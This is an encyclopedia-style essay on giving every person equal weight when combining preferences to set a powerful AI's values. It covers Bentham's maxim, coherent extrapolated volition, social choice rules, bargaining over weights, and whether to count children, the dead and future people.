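# Equal weighting of persons in aggregating preferences for AI values

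## What equal weighting means and where the proposal comes from

Equal weighting is a rule for group decisions that gives each person's preferences the same weight when they are combined into one choice. In work on artificial intelligence, it is proposed as an answer to the question of whose values a powerful AI should act on. People disagree about what such a system should do, and its builders are a tiny and unrepresentative group. So some writers propose that the AI should act on everyone's preferences together, counting each person's equally. But "the same weight" has at least four meanings, and the same AI serving the same people would behave differently under each.

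### The maxim ascribed to Bentham

The idea is usually summed up in the slogan "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Writers credit it to Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English jurist who gave utilitarianism its systematic form. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or law is the one that produces the most happiness. The attribution comes from a later utilitarian, John Stuart Mill, according to Guidi's *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*. Ben-David, in *Security, Equality, Impartiality, and Bentham's Dictum*, could not confirm that Bentham ever used Mill's wording. Bentham did, however, hold that a lawmaker must count everyone's interests equally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015).

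Under the maxim, counting people equally means only that the same amount of pain adds the same amount to the total, whoever feels it. Bentham valued a pleasure or pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, among other things, and then by the number of people it reached. A person in agony therefore adds more to the total than a person who is mildly annoyed. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian whom Ben-David quotes, read the maxim as making the goal precise, not as a rule for handing things out evenly. Bentham's view of money shows the difference. He thought an extra pound brings more happiness to a poor person than to a rich one, so counting their happiness equally is a reason to give the pound to the poor person.

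*Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* (2009) observes that commentators usually take the maxim as a reminder to leave nobody out of the sum. A person who is included can still lose to the others' larger total. Bentham did worry about people being left out, and late in life he gave up the formula "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" because it could justify inordinate sacrifices by a minority. He argued that if a lawmaker ignores the minority's feelings and counts only the majority's, the happiness of the whole community goes down.

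### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), applied the idea to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV, 2004). He asked what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, ought to do if its builders could make it do anything they chose. His answer was that it should do what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. For example, if someone asks for box A because they think it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, their extrapolated wish is for box B. The AI would estimate such wishes for everyone alive, act where they agree, and hold back where they conflict or where it cannot predict them. CEV is only a starting procedure, and the AI would replace it if humanity's extrapolated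 wishes favoured another arrangement.

Yudkowsky argued that the programmers are ordinary people who "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He also strongly disliked the suggestion of giving wiser and kinder people more weight. He thought it resembled disenfranchisement, and that a programmer who wrote a private definition of wisdom into the machine would be taking over the world by proxy. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an example in which Fred pays for the project, Grace works on it, and Evelyn has decided not to oppose it. The AI extrapolates the volitions of all three, along with those of Alice, Bob, Carol and Dennis, and weights them equally.

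### Three decisions that come before the AI

CEV is a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules that turn individual preferences into collective decisions, but for years hardly anyone who wrote about CEV treated it as one. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) did, and it divided the design work into three decisions: standing (whose preferences to include), measurement (how to find out what each of those individuals prefers), and aggregation (how to combine their preferences into one ranking, choice or policy).

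Baum's running example is self-driving cars. Driving faster suits the people in the car, while driving slower saves energy and suits nearly everyone else. One study that Baum cites found a 13% variation in energy efficiency per mile depending on how the car's makers program it. A car that learns its style from its occupants gives standing only to them, so it will probably drive faster. Even for a single person, the result depends on how preferences are measured. An environmentalist who happens to drive fast would appear to prefer speed if the car learned from her driving, but saving energy if it used a questionnaire, and either could arguably be her true view.

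One example of aggregation is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. The users who talked to it most had the most influence, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Baum thinks giving each person one vote might have produced better results.

Equal weighting in the narrow sense is a rule for aggregating preferences. It doesn't determine who is on the list of people or whether the driving record or the questionnaire should count. A designer could weight everyone on the list equally and still have fixed most of the outcome by choosing who is on it.

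Baum argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI as well, even though it will be cleverer than they are. To find out who should count, the AI must consult somebody, and whoever chose those people has already decided on standing. Democracies face the same regress over who gets to vote on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that designers who rely on social choice still impose something on the world, though less than those who write in a moral theory directly.

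Yudkowsky had already granted part of this when he wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He hoped the process could correct its own starting point. Programmers would start from the billions of humans now alive, and those humans' extrapolated wishes would determine whether, say, chimpanzees are included in the next round. The 2004 paper leaves open whether different starting points would all lead to the same place or each would settle into an end state that looks best by its own standard.

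The history of women's suffrage gives some support to both writers. An all-male electorate did eventually admit women, so a process can correct its own rule about who counts. But the men decided when, and a group that existing voters never come to care about might never be admitted. Baum is therefore right that someone has to choose the starting point. How much that choice matters depends on whether different starting points converge, which neither writer shows.

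### Four kinds of equality

Suppose those earlier decisions have been made. One AI controls a hundred self-driving cars that a hundred people share. Sixty of them want the cars to drive fast and forty want them to drive slowly. All hundred have standing and have answered honestly, so the only remaining step is to aggregate their preferences.

The AI may know only how each person ranks the options, or it may also know how strongly they prefer one to another. An ordinal preference is just the ranking, such as fast driving above slow driving. A cardinal utility gives each option a number that also reflects the strength of the preference. If someone gives fast driving 10, slow driving 9 and having no car 0, the choice of speed matters to them far less than having a car at all.

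As with temperature scales, the zero point and unit size of these numbers are arbitrary. Multiplying all of one person's numbers by five doesn't change what that person wants, so a one-point gap on my scale need not be as large as a one-point gap on yours. Judging that one person's gain is bigger than another's is an interpersonal comparison, which can't be made from the numbers alone. One way of trying to make such comparisons is normalisation, which rescales everyone's utilities to a common range or spread. Baum notes that using strength of preference makes both measurement and aggregation more demanding.

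Four different rules can now all claim to treat the hundred people equally.

| Kind of equality | What each person has | What the cars do | What the AI has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vote | One ballot | All drive fast | Each person's ranking |
| Equal weight in a sum of utilities | The same multiplier on their utility | Depends on how much each side cares | Utilities it can compare between people |
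| Equal share of control or resources | One car in the hundred | 60 drive fast, 40 slowly | What each person does with their share |
| Equal chance of deciding | One ticket in a lottery | All fast with 60% probability, all slow with 40% | The ranking of the person drawn |

The majority vote would come out the same at 51 to 49 as at 99 to 1, no matter how much the losing side minded. Baum warns that a strict rule of one vote per individual can lead to a tyranny of the majority. Which units get equal votes also matters. Each American state has two senators regardless of population, so the states have equal representation in the Senate, but a resident of a small state has more say than a resident of a large one.

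Bentham's maxim belongs with the sum. Let each of the sixty gain $g$ from having fast cars instead of slow ones, and let each of the forty lose $h$. Adding up with equal weights, the AI picks fast driving when

$$60g > 40h,$$

that is, when $h$ is less than one and a half times $g$. If everyone cares equally, the sixty win. If the sixty are merely a bit impatient and the forty care twice as much, the totals are 60 against 80 and the cars slow down. Nobody's weight has changed between the two cases. But the second result depends entirely on the claim that the forty care twice as much, which is an interpersonal comparison.

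Equal shares avoid that comparison and leave the minority with something. When there are many issues to settle, they also allow strength of feeling to count. In Arbital's scenario, each person holds a share of influence over the Earth's future and chooses where to use it. Someone who cares greatly about animals can use much of their share to protect them, leaving less for everything else. People then weigh their own preferences against each other, and nobody has to measure one person's preferences against another's. However, many decisions cannot be divided this way. Sixty cars can drive fast while forty drive slowly, but all hundred have to keep to the same side of the road.

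The AI can choose which side to drive on by lottery. It draws one of the hundred names and does what that person prefers, a rule known as random dictatorship. On average, each side gets what equal shares would have given it, but any single draw gives one side everything. Tossing a coin between fast and slow would instead weight the two camps equally, giving each a 50% chance. Each of the forty would then have a larger share of the chance (1.25 percentage points) than each of the sixty (about 0.83). The two methods give the same odds only when the camps are the same size, as in Arbital's case of two people who cannot agree on a juice and let a coin decide.

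Equal chances can go badly wrong as the fallback for a negotiation, where a randomly chosen person takes charge if talks fail. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the problem. Suppose one person in a hundred sincerely wants to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If each of the other ninety-nine would create heaven, the lottery is worth $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$ to each of them, slightly worse than getting nothing. So even though everyone has an equal chance of taking charge, the ninety-nine would do better to give that one person all the resources in return for a promise to do no harm.

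### Which kind of equality CEV calls for

Yudkowsky speaks of votes in his remark about programmers, but he rejects simple majority rule in the paper. How far humanity agrees on something depends on how many people want it and how strongly and clearly they want it, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% might give way to a strong, clear one of 10%. If preferences were simply added up and the other 30% were indifferent, each member of the smaller group would have to care more than six times as much as each member of the larger one for this to happen.

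CEV as the paper first describes it also differs from a plain sum. It requires more agreement to bring about a specific outcome than to prevent one, and on some questions it would do nothing. In Arbital's example, an AI should stop a runaway machine from killing everyone, since nearly all people would want it to, but should leave pizza toppings alone. It might also leave the speed of the cars alone if the pollution from fast driving did not reach the people who voted for slow.

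Even these rules were provisional. Before finishing the paper, Yudkowsky had come to think that building them into the starting procedure might make it too hard for people to agree to replace it with a better one. He instead treated them as features of a world that humanity might choose to live in, to be included in the starting procedure only if they did not get in the way of rewriting it. The 2004 proposal therefore leaves the rule for combining everyone's wishes unfinished, though it does establish that no programmer gets a bigger say than anyone else.

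## Whether to give everyone equal weight

Someone who builds a powerful AI could base its values entirely on their own preferences. If they weighted all of the world's roughly eight billion people equally, they would have only about one eight-billionth of the say. The case for equal weights therefore has to persuade people who could choose otherwise. It rests partly on fairness and partly on what happens if they refuse.

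### The case for equality

Arbital's argument from fairness is mostly that one shouldn't be a jerk. A programmer who thinks volcano lairs are neat and has the AI give one to everyone isn't being selfish, but is still being a jerk to everybody who doesn't want one. A programmer who has the AI extrapolate only the volitions of friends is being a jerk to everyone else. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal, quotes the 2004 paper in which Yudkowsky calls implementing CEV "just my attempt not to be a jerk".

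People can also agree on a procedure while disagreeing about what it will produce. In an example from Arbital, one physicist, Millikan, thinks an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and another, Nannikan, thinks it is a million times lighter. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's figure or with one in between. But both might accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence, especially if it hasn't yet given an answer.

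Values might work similarly. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes instead of Bob's. To win over Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, she would have to convince them that her extrapolated wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are. But if they care about how close the AI's goals are to their own wishes, they may as well ask it to extrapolate theirs too. Extrapolating everyone's wishes is then a Schelling point, an option that people converge on because it stands out, even when they cannot negotiate.

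This is a better argument for including everyone than for weighting everyone equally. Carol doesn't know what the AI will find when it extrapolates her, but she knows whether she is rich, whether she works for the project and which country she lives in. If she is rich, she can accept the whole procedure and still ask for weights that increase with wealth.

Equal weights might also give people less reason to fight over who controls the AI. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) warns of a race to the bottom in which everyone rushes to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with their own values and destroys a lot of value. A comment on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* applies similar reasoning to fanatics. Excluding people, even those whose wishes seem plainly bad, makes it harder to agree on what the AI should aim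 for, because everyone else then has to wonder whether the builders will exclude them too.

### Rival weights

The people who fund and build the AI can ask for weights based on contribution, since it wouldn't exist without them. They can also argue that including everyone else is risky, because strangers' extrapolated wishes might contain something horrible. A third argument they can make is that if giving strangers a say is right, the contributors' own extrapolated wishes will favour doing it, so nothing is lost by starting with the contributors alone. Arbital uses arguments of this form for leaving out animals, and concedes that on their own they would also justify leaving out everyone but the contributors. It still includes all humans because other people can withdraw their support, or get angry at someone who seems to be taking over the world.

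Contribution is also hard to measure. Arbital suggests some mix of what a person achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did relative to what they could have done. A billionaire who gives away a small fraction of their fortune scores well on the first measure and badly on the last.

Weights based on wealth or political power have a more practical defence. A large investor or a government can obstruct the project, regulate it or start a rival, and may do so if the deal offers it too little. Someone can therefore defend these weights as a concession needed to keep everyone in the deal, without thinking that a rich person's wishes matter more.

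Supporters of weighting by country can make a similar case. A treaty about AI would need governments to sign and enforce it, and the UN General Assembly already gives each member state one vote. A small state might refuse to join an arrangement in which billions of others outweigh its people. But one vote per country would give Tuvalu's roughly ten thousand people as much weight as India's more than 1.4 billion, so each Tuvaluan would count as much as about 140,000 Indians.

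Asking everyone which weights are fair, and giving each answer equal weight, doesn't get around the disagreement. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, three people find a pie. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks the fair thing is to take equal account of everyone's ideas about fairness. Suppose they follow Xannon, count Zaire's demand as one of the ideas, and average the three. Xannon's proposal is the average itself, so Zaire's share $x$ has to satisfy

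$$x = \frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{3} + x}{3},$$

which gives Zaire two thirds of the pie and the other two a sixth each. The essay's author would unhesitatingly call a third each fair. Xannon's rule treats the three opinions equally and rewards the person who asked for the most.

### The people whose cooperation is needed

A commenter on Arbital doubts that equal weighting stands out from the alternatives as much as its supporters think. In the commenter's example, Alice wants equal weight for each living person, while Bob wants it for every creature the AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weights to match people's current influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for every human who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for the people who would have existed in future generations. Each has a case, and the commenter thinks these are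 a tiny fraction of the plausible options.

The commenter then argues that equal weights work against the goal of avoiding conflict. If the aim is to get people to cooperate, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal weights would give almost every researcher, investor and regulator an incentive to defect by massively reducing their current influence.

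Made-up numbers show how large the incentive to refuse cooperation could be. Say a laboratory of a hundred people has a 1% chance of ending up in sole control if it refuses to cooperate. Under equal weights, its staff would hold one 80-millionth of the control. If they care only about their share of control over the future, refusing is worth 800,000 times as much to them as cooperating. Even if refusing started a race with a 90% chance of destroying everything, and they had their 1% chance of sole control only if it didn't, refusing would still be worth 80,000 times as much.

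Fairness doesn't clearly favour equality either, according to the same comment. Suppose you were about to become dictator of the world and wanted to treat people decently. People would justifiably object whether you divided all resources equally among everyone alive or left everything where it is.

One reply is that a powerful AI will make the world so rich that the size of anyone's share hardly matters. Suppose Carol controls a millionth of the world's wealth, which is 8,000 times an equal share. If wealth grows more than 8,000-fold, an equal share would make her richer than she is today. If she wants a comfortable life, good doctors and a few nice houses, she would have little reason to fight for a larger share, probably long before wealth grows that much.

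Now suppose she wants as much of the universe as possible left as wilderness. With an equal share of the much richer world, she could still protect more wilderness than she can today. But she could protect eight thousand times as much under weights based on wealth, and extra wilderness never stops mattering to her the way extra houses would. The commenter accepts the reply for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about the world at large, and those preferences compete for resources.

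According to a comment in *peterbarnett's Shortform*, Nick Bostrom has argued that humans could get almost all of what they want even if most resources went to "super-beneficiaries", beings that gain far more from resources than humans do. That could be true if most of what people want takes few resources. People with such modest wants would be better off with a guaranteed equal share than with a 1% chance of everything, so if the laboratory's staff are like this, they would have no reason to refuse an equal share. Growth does much less to resolve conflicts between people with ambitions for the whole future, and it seems plausible that such people are overrepresented among those who set out to build such an AI.

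### If most people would endorse harm

Someone replied on Arbital by pointing the commenter to newly added sections of the article, but doubted that they would satisfy. One section covers the "selfish bastards" problem. In it, Fred, Grace and Evelyn have funded the AI, worked on it and agreed not to oppose it. They worry that even after a sound extrapolation, perhaps 90% of people would endorse a world in which they had rights themselves but could own artificial people and hurt them.

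If the AI simply added up the strength of everyone's preferences, the other 10% could prevent this only if they objected, on average, more than nine times as strongly as the majority wanted it. The scenario assumes they don't, because the majority want so much to be personal God-Emperors. The artificial people's own preferences aren't counted, so their suffering affects the sum only if humans object to it.

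Other rules need a much smaller majority. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers AIs that act on the extrapolated wishes of billions of people and always pick an option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. If 51% of people agree about everything, their favourite always wins, whatever it does to the other 49%.

In the 90% case, the usual reasons for sharing control don't apply. Being fair to the majority means being unfair to the artificial people. The majority never supported the project or even permitted it, so the contributors wouldn't be betraying supporters by overruling them. The contributors also can't justify sharing control as deferring to a wiser process, because they don't think it is wiser.

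If the contributors could look at the result and cancel it if it horrified them, they would be tempted to override anything they disliked. Ancient Greeks who had built such an AI and looked at its plans might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. Arbital's remedy is therefore to base the veto on the contributors' extrapolated wishes.

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth. If any extrapolated person worries about the check to come, the AI deletes the worry, so that the check cannot influence the result.
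2. The AI extrapolates the contributors alone, weighted by contribution, and takes an up-or-down vote from them on everyone's result. They cannot amend it. The AI also removes any thought that they might do better by holding out for the fallback, because the vote is meant to catch only results that are too horrible to allow.
3. If the vote is yes, the AI acts on everyone's result. If it is no, the AI extrapolates all living humans again, but drops the parts of their decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if given unchecked power.
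4. The contributors vote up or down on this fallback, again with strategic thoughts removed.
5. If they approve it, the AI acts on it. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and people rethink what to do.

Suppose Alice demands that the AI include the part of her that would have overruled everyone else. The fallback is for the contributors to overrule that part, which has some poetic justice. If overruling people is acceptable, she has no grounds for complaint.

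Whether this still counts as equal weighting depends on how far down the list the AI gets. If the contributors approve everyone's result, the AI carries out exactly what the equal weights produced. But Fred still had a power that Alice lacked, because his wishes could have helped to stop the plan. That power is much smaller than writing the plan, since the contributors can only reject the world's answer, not replace it with their own.

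The fallback departs much further from equality. In the scenario, it could remove most of the weight from nine people in ten, so that the remaining tenth would decide nearly everything. This is close to giving kinder people more weight, but it applies only after a failed vote and uses a narrower test than kindness in general. "Equal weighting subject to a contributors' veto" describes the scheme better than "equal weighting" does.

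Whether the artificial people are safe also depends on how decent the contributors are. If Fred and Grace, once extrapolated, care as little about them as the majority does, the vote is yes and the slavery goes ahead. Someone outside the project who does care about them has no second vote.

### Deep democracy and one vote for each living human

John proposes what he calls deep democracy, in which an AGI follows a process that responds to everything each person values and to how much they value it. He offers it as the next-best option for people who might like an AGI with their own values but can't have one, object to having one on principle, or fear the race that would follow if everyone tried to get one. Unlike majority rule, deep democracy would leave some place in the future for everyone's values, even very odd ones.

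John also raises the possibility that value follows something like a power law, with some things worth astronomically more than everything else. Suppose 1% of people favour a use of resources that is really worth 1,000 per unit, and everyone else favours uses worth 1. Majority rule produces 1 per unit. Equal shares produce about 11, because the 1% use their share well. But giving everything to one randomly chosen person also produces about 11 on average, so this is a reason to share only if a sure 11 is better than a 1% chance of 1,000. Someone who holds the rare view and has a better than 1% chance of seizing control would do better on average by trying, unless the fight would use up or destroy too much.

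Critics replied that deep democracy sounds good almost by definition when no rule is specified, but that any actual rule has to trade some people's wishes against others'. They also questioned the assumption that there will be a single AGI with a single set of values. Companies sell many specialised models, which mostly do what customers ask. If that continues, trade will keep doing some of what John wants from democracy, and redistributing wealth might do more for equality than choosing an AI's values. This argument seems right for a world of many competing AIs, but it is less useful if one system ends up in control, which is the case CEV was meant for.

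*Democratising AI alignment* favoured a democratic approach, but its author later added a note reporting less faith in the idea. The note cites the threat of populist drift, the short time left to improve public education before very capable AI arrives, and the difficulty of getting AI companies to use public input meaningfully. The author now leans towards a mixture of basic values modelled on human rights, advice from experts and the public, and some room for regions and individuals to adjust the AI.

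Commenters on *Moral Alignment*, a post proposing that AI should be good for all sentient beings, debated giving one vote to each living human. One defended a humans-only process on the ground that you include those you have to coordinate with, whatever you think of anyone's moral status. Another pointed out that if inclusion follows from bargaining power, employees of AI companies and heads of state will probably end up with far more than an equal say.

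The defender of equal votes agreed that this is a hard bargaining problem, but thought any reasonable set of weights was so much better than a fight over world domination that the details weren't worth arguing about. Equal votes are simple, and people find it harder to coordinate on more complicated proposals. The sceptic knew of no bargain that had ended with everyone in the world weighted equally, and thought it far more likely that a few powerful people would agree on some ad hoc split. The defender answered that people would want to audit the AI's instructions, which favours simple principles, and doubted that a very unequal deal could avoid setting off a race. Countries already govern themselves by something surprisingly close to one person, one vote.

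That precedent may not carry over. If governments give ordinary people a say because their labour and ideas are too valuable to waste, AI could weaken that reason by making both less valuable. The sceptic's prediction seems more likely. A simple rule helps people who all want a deal choose one, but it does little to persuade a party that expects to win without a deal.

Bargaining also offers nothing to people who have nothing to bargain with. Uncontacted tribes, for example, have never heard of AI and could not obstruct the project if they wanted to, so a deal among the powerful would give them a say only if one of the parties happened to care about them. Arbital includes them, partly for practical reasons such as keeping the boundary of who counts simple, but mainly because ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems like something a jerk would do.

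## Counting children, the dead and future people

Children are by far the largest group of living people with no bargaining power. On UN estimates, about 2.4 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people are under 18, the voting age in most countries. SceneNow's *Egypt’s Child Population Reaches 39.7 Million in Early 2025* puts their share of the world population at 29.3%. UNICEF's *The State of the World's Children 2024* gives a slightly lower count, 2.3 billion, and predicts roughly the same number in the 2050s. An AI that gave equal weight to every adult and none to children would therefore leave out nearly three in ten living people.

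Counting only adults would also shift influence towards countries with older populations. In Egypt, 36.8% of people are under 18, so its share of the total influence would be about a tenth smaller than its share of the world's population.

### Leaving it to the adults

Electoral law usually excludes children because they are thought to lack the intellectual and moral capacity for reasoned judgment. Baum thinks excluding them from decisions about an AI's values may not matter greatly as long as parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children, both privately and through governments and community groups. It could still bias the AI's values on some issues. For example, young people are generally more accepting of gay, bisexual and transgender people, which might matter for an AI that chats with people on social media.

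Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), in *Give Parents the Vote*, argue that parents' own votes don't protect children enough. Parents are 19% of American citizens, children are 23% and everyone else is 58%. Parents probably think of their children when they vote, but they have only about a quarter of the possible votes. If children counted too, families would have 42%. Kleinfeld and Sachs blame children's political weakness for schools staying closed during the COVID pandemic while bars and restaurants reopened. The closures had other causes as well, so we can't tell from them how much difference children's votes would have made.

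Other figures also suggest a large effect. *Give Young Adults the Vote* (Stephanopoulos, 2025) reports that the median American voter was 51 in the 2020 presidential election and 55 in the 2022 midterms, while the median citizen was 38. Low turnout among young adults explains part of that gap, but Stephanopoulos estimates that letting children vote would still lower the median voter's age by about a decade.

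### A lower voting age

The smallest change is to lower the voting age slightly. In *Votes at 16* (2026), the UK Government defends a bill to give 16- and 17-year-olds the vote, on the grounds that today's decisions will affect their entire lives. When the House of Lords debated the bill in November 2026, critics accused ministers of "gerrymandering the franchise", as Llewelyn (2026) reported in *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age to 16*. Amendments listed in the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) would keep the voting age at 18, set it at 17 instead, or require a referendum.

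Anyone who chooses whom an AI counts is open to the same accusation, because they often know which way a group leans before deciding whether to include it. Stephanopoulos, whose own proposal would currently help Democrats, feels the need to point out that it would have helped Republicans at times in the past.

Several places have already lowered the voting age, and the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026) collects the results. In Austria, Scotland and Germany, people who got the vote at 16 or 17 were more likely to keep voting into their twenties than people who first voted at 18. They also tended to have higher turnout at their first election. The likely reason is that most 16-year-olds still live at home and go to school, while many 18-year-olds have just moved away. Austrians who got the vote early were less cynical about politics than older voters. In Scotland,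 newly enfranchised teenagers from all social groups were equally likely to be politically engaged, at least at first. Two thirds of Scottish adults opposed the change beforehand, but up to 60% supported it afterwards.

The Society campaigns for votes at 16, so it had a reason to pick favourable studies. Nearly all of this evidence is about whether young people take part, while an AI's designer would mostly want to know whether they have preferences worth counting and whether counting them changes the outcome. There is very little evidence on outcomes. Stephanopoulos notes that only a dozen American municipalities let 16-year-olds vote, some only for school boards, which is too few to study how policy shifts.

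The evidence that teenagers have preferences is better. The Pew Research Center asked 13- to 17-year-olds and adults the same questions. Stephanopoulos finds that the teenagers' answers were more liberal than the adults', but finds no sign that they were more confused. If that is right, 16 is too high a cut-off for an AI that can ask people what they want.

Lowering the voting age from 18 to 16 would add only two of the eighteen year groups now excluded, leaving about eight in nine children uncounted. The Children's Voting Colloquium lists a Massachusetts bill and a California lawsuit that aim to abolish minimum voting ages altogether, but a one-year-old would still be unable to vote even with the right to do so.

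### Votes cast by parents

Kleinfeld and Sachs would have parents vote for their children. This is often known as Demeny voting, after the demographer Paul Demeny. Each child has one full vote. A sole parent casts all of it, and two parents cast half each, so that they are free to disagree. With $n$ children, each parent in a couple therefore casts

$$1 + \frac{n}{2}$$

votes.

| Household | Votes per adult | Votes in the household |
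|---|---|---|
| Childless couple | 1 | 2 |
| Single parent, one child | 2 | 2 |
| Couple, one child | 1.5 | 3 |
| Couple, two children | 2 | 4 |
| Couple, six children | 4 | 8 |

In one of Kleinfeld and Sachs's examples, a mother has sole custody of one child and shares three more with her current partner, so she casts 3.5 votes.

Suppose a town has 60 childless adults and 20 couples with three children each. The parents all want a new school, and the childless adults all want lower taxes. If only adults vote, the school loses by 60 to 40. If parents also cast their children's votes, it wins by 100 to 60, and each parent has two and a half times the influence of a childless adult.

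The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg objects that extra weight for families undermines the political rights of people who choose not to have them. Kleinfeld and Sachs reply that each of the town's 160 people now counts once, and that the childless were never entitled to win just because the children on the other side weren't counted. They add that the present system isn't neutral either, because American states get House seats according to their whole population, children included. Adults in a place with many children therefore get some extra influence, with no duty to use it for the children. An AI would reproduce this if it divided influence between countries by total population and then consulted only adults.

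This reply works if parents vote as their children would want, or at least in their children's interests. Suppose half of the town's 60 children would prefer lower taxes, perhaps because they hate school. Counting everyone's real preferences gives 70 for the school and 90 against. Parental voting would then produce the opposite of the result equal weighting calls for, by a wide margin.

To gauge how often parents and children disagree, Stephanopoulos cites Pew surveys in which 70% of American teenagers wanted a more active government, compared with 53% of Generation X, the cohort that included the typical parent at the time. Similarly, 59% of the teenagers and 40% of Generation X thought official forms should offer gender options besides man and woman. These adults are only a rough stand-in for the teenagers' own parents. When a 2023 survey asked teenagers directly, 23% called themselves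 more liberal than their parents, 14% called themselves more conservative, and the majority reported neither. Parents look like decent proxies for most teenagers, but their errors lean conservative, so they don't cancel out.

Stephanopoulos would therefore give children's votes to young adults. If a neighbourhood has 150 children and 100 voters aged 18 to 29, each of those voters would cast 2.5 votes. Young adults' answers typically differ from teenagers' by only a few percentage points. Assigning votes by neighbourhood also avoids deciding which parent votes for a child in foster care or after a divorce.

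Kleinfeld and Sachs want someone who can decide what a child's interests are, as parents do when they choose a school or consent to surgery, even if the child would vote differently. A 22-year-old stranger with similar politics is a poor choice by that standard. Parents only need to do better than the median voter, who currently gets the child's influence. Kleinfeld and Sachs are open to a lower voting age for children old enough to have political views of their own, and Stephanopoulos also prefers letting such children vote directly.

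So they disagree about what a proxy is for. An AI meant to satisfy preferences should side with Stephanopoulos on a 15-year-old, who has preferences. A baby has no opinions for a proxy to match, and the parents' knowledge of that baby seems worth more than a political similarity that won't exist for years.

Fishkin (2025), in *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, rejects proxies for a different reason. He regards voting as a collective act in which each voter has a duty to choose what is best for the whole community, unlike a medical decision made for one child. Whether this objection applies to AI values depends on what people are asked to give. Leaving out a toddler excludes only a very inexperienced judge if people are asked what would be best for everyone, but if they are asked what they want for their own lives, no one speaks for the toddler's. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025)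 note in *What Is Voting For?* that all four scholars, despite these disagreements, think the present exclusion of children is wrong.

### What a child would want as an adult

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would work out what a child would want with an adult's knowledge and time to think, so no parent or stranger would have to vote for the child. Arbital's account of CEV includes very young children among the people whose volitions count.

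A baby's values are hard to extrapolate because she could become many different adults. Suppose a girl would grow up devout if her parents raise her in their village, and secular if they move to the city next year. A 40-year-old already has values to start from, but for the baby the AI must first choose an upbringing. If it picks the most likely one, her parents' values affect the result through their plans for her, and a devout couple with six children may again have several times the influence of a childless one. If it averages over many possible upbringings, someone has to decide which to include and how to weight them. The AI may also be about to change education, work and family life everywhere, in which case its own decision partly determines the adult it is supposed to consult.

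Counting only the future adult's preferences can also be bad for the child. Many adults are glad that someone made them practise the piano. An AI that gave the child's present wishes no weight of their own might therefore approve of a fairly miserable childhood. It might be better to use the child's own preferences where they exist and extrapolate where they don't, so that actual preferences gradually replace extrapolated ones as the child grows up.

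Extrapolating a child's preferences works better on questions where the adults she might become would agree. Whatever she grows up to believe, she will almost certainly be glad that nobody injured her, starved her or left her unable to read.

Some adults can't state preferences either. By 2050 as many as fifteen million Americans may have dementia, nearly 4% of the population. Kleinfeld and Sachs would let court-appointed guardians vote for adults who have lost the vote through incapacity. They wouldn't let nursing homes do this, because a home's relationship to its residents is bureaucratic. Critics think that replacing a person's choice with someone else's demeans the person. Kleinfeld and Sachs answer that these adults already can't vote, so a proxy takes nothing from them. An AI extrapolating preferences would have more evidence for most people with dementia than for a baby, because they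 made choices for decades before they became ill. Those choices can conflict with what they want now, as when a lifelong vegetarian starts asking for meat. Someone with a profound disability from birth may have no such record, and the AI would have to rely on their behaviour and on the people who know them well.

### The dead

Roughly 110 billion people have died, by the usual estimates. If each of them counted as much as a living person, the living would have about 7% of the total weight.

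Arbital leaves the dead out, though it admits that some of the usual grounds for exclusion don't apply to them. Some dead people contributed to the project, such as I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote early on about machines cleverer than people. Their wishes are also less likely to be alien than those of animals or extraterrestrials. Arbital excludes them for practical reasons. "Everyone still alive" is a simple group to agree on, and it contains everybody in the current political process. If it would be fair to include someone like the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, a supermajority of the living can decide to do so once the AI has extrapolated them. If they decide not to, he can't object.

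Most of Arbital's reasons for leaving out the dead apply to infants too. A supermajority of extrapolated adults could add infants to the list as easily as it could add Szilard. Infants take no part in politics and can't complain about an AI switched on this year. A group of all living adults would be about as simple to describe as one that also includes infants. Arbital therefore needs other reasons to include infants but not the dead.

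It gives four reasons for including infants. Two are the same as for uncontacted tribes: not being a jerk and keeping the boundary simple. The other two are that infants' relatives might take offence and that infants will be present in the future that the AI shapes. Not being a jerk mostly restates the conclusion. Relatives can also take offence on behalf of the dead. Simplicity doesn't favour counting all living people over counting all living adults.

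A baby's claim seems stronger than Szilard's because the baby will live with the results for perhaps eighty years, while Szilard is dead. This may not be a decisive reason to leave out the dead, since some people care about what happens after they die, and we honour wills partly for that reason.

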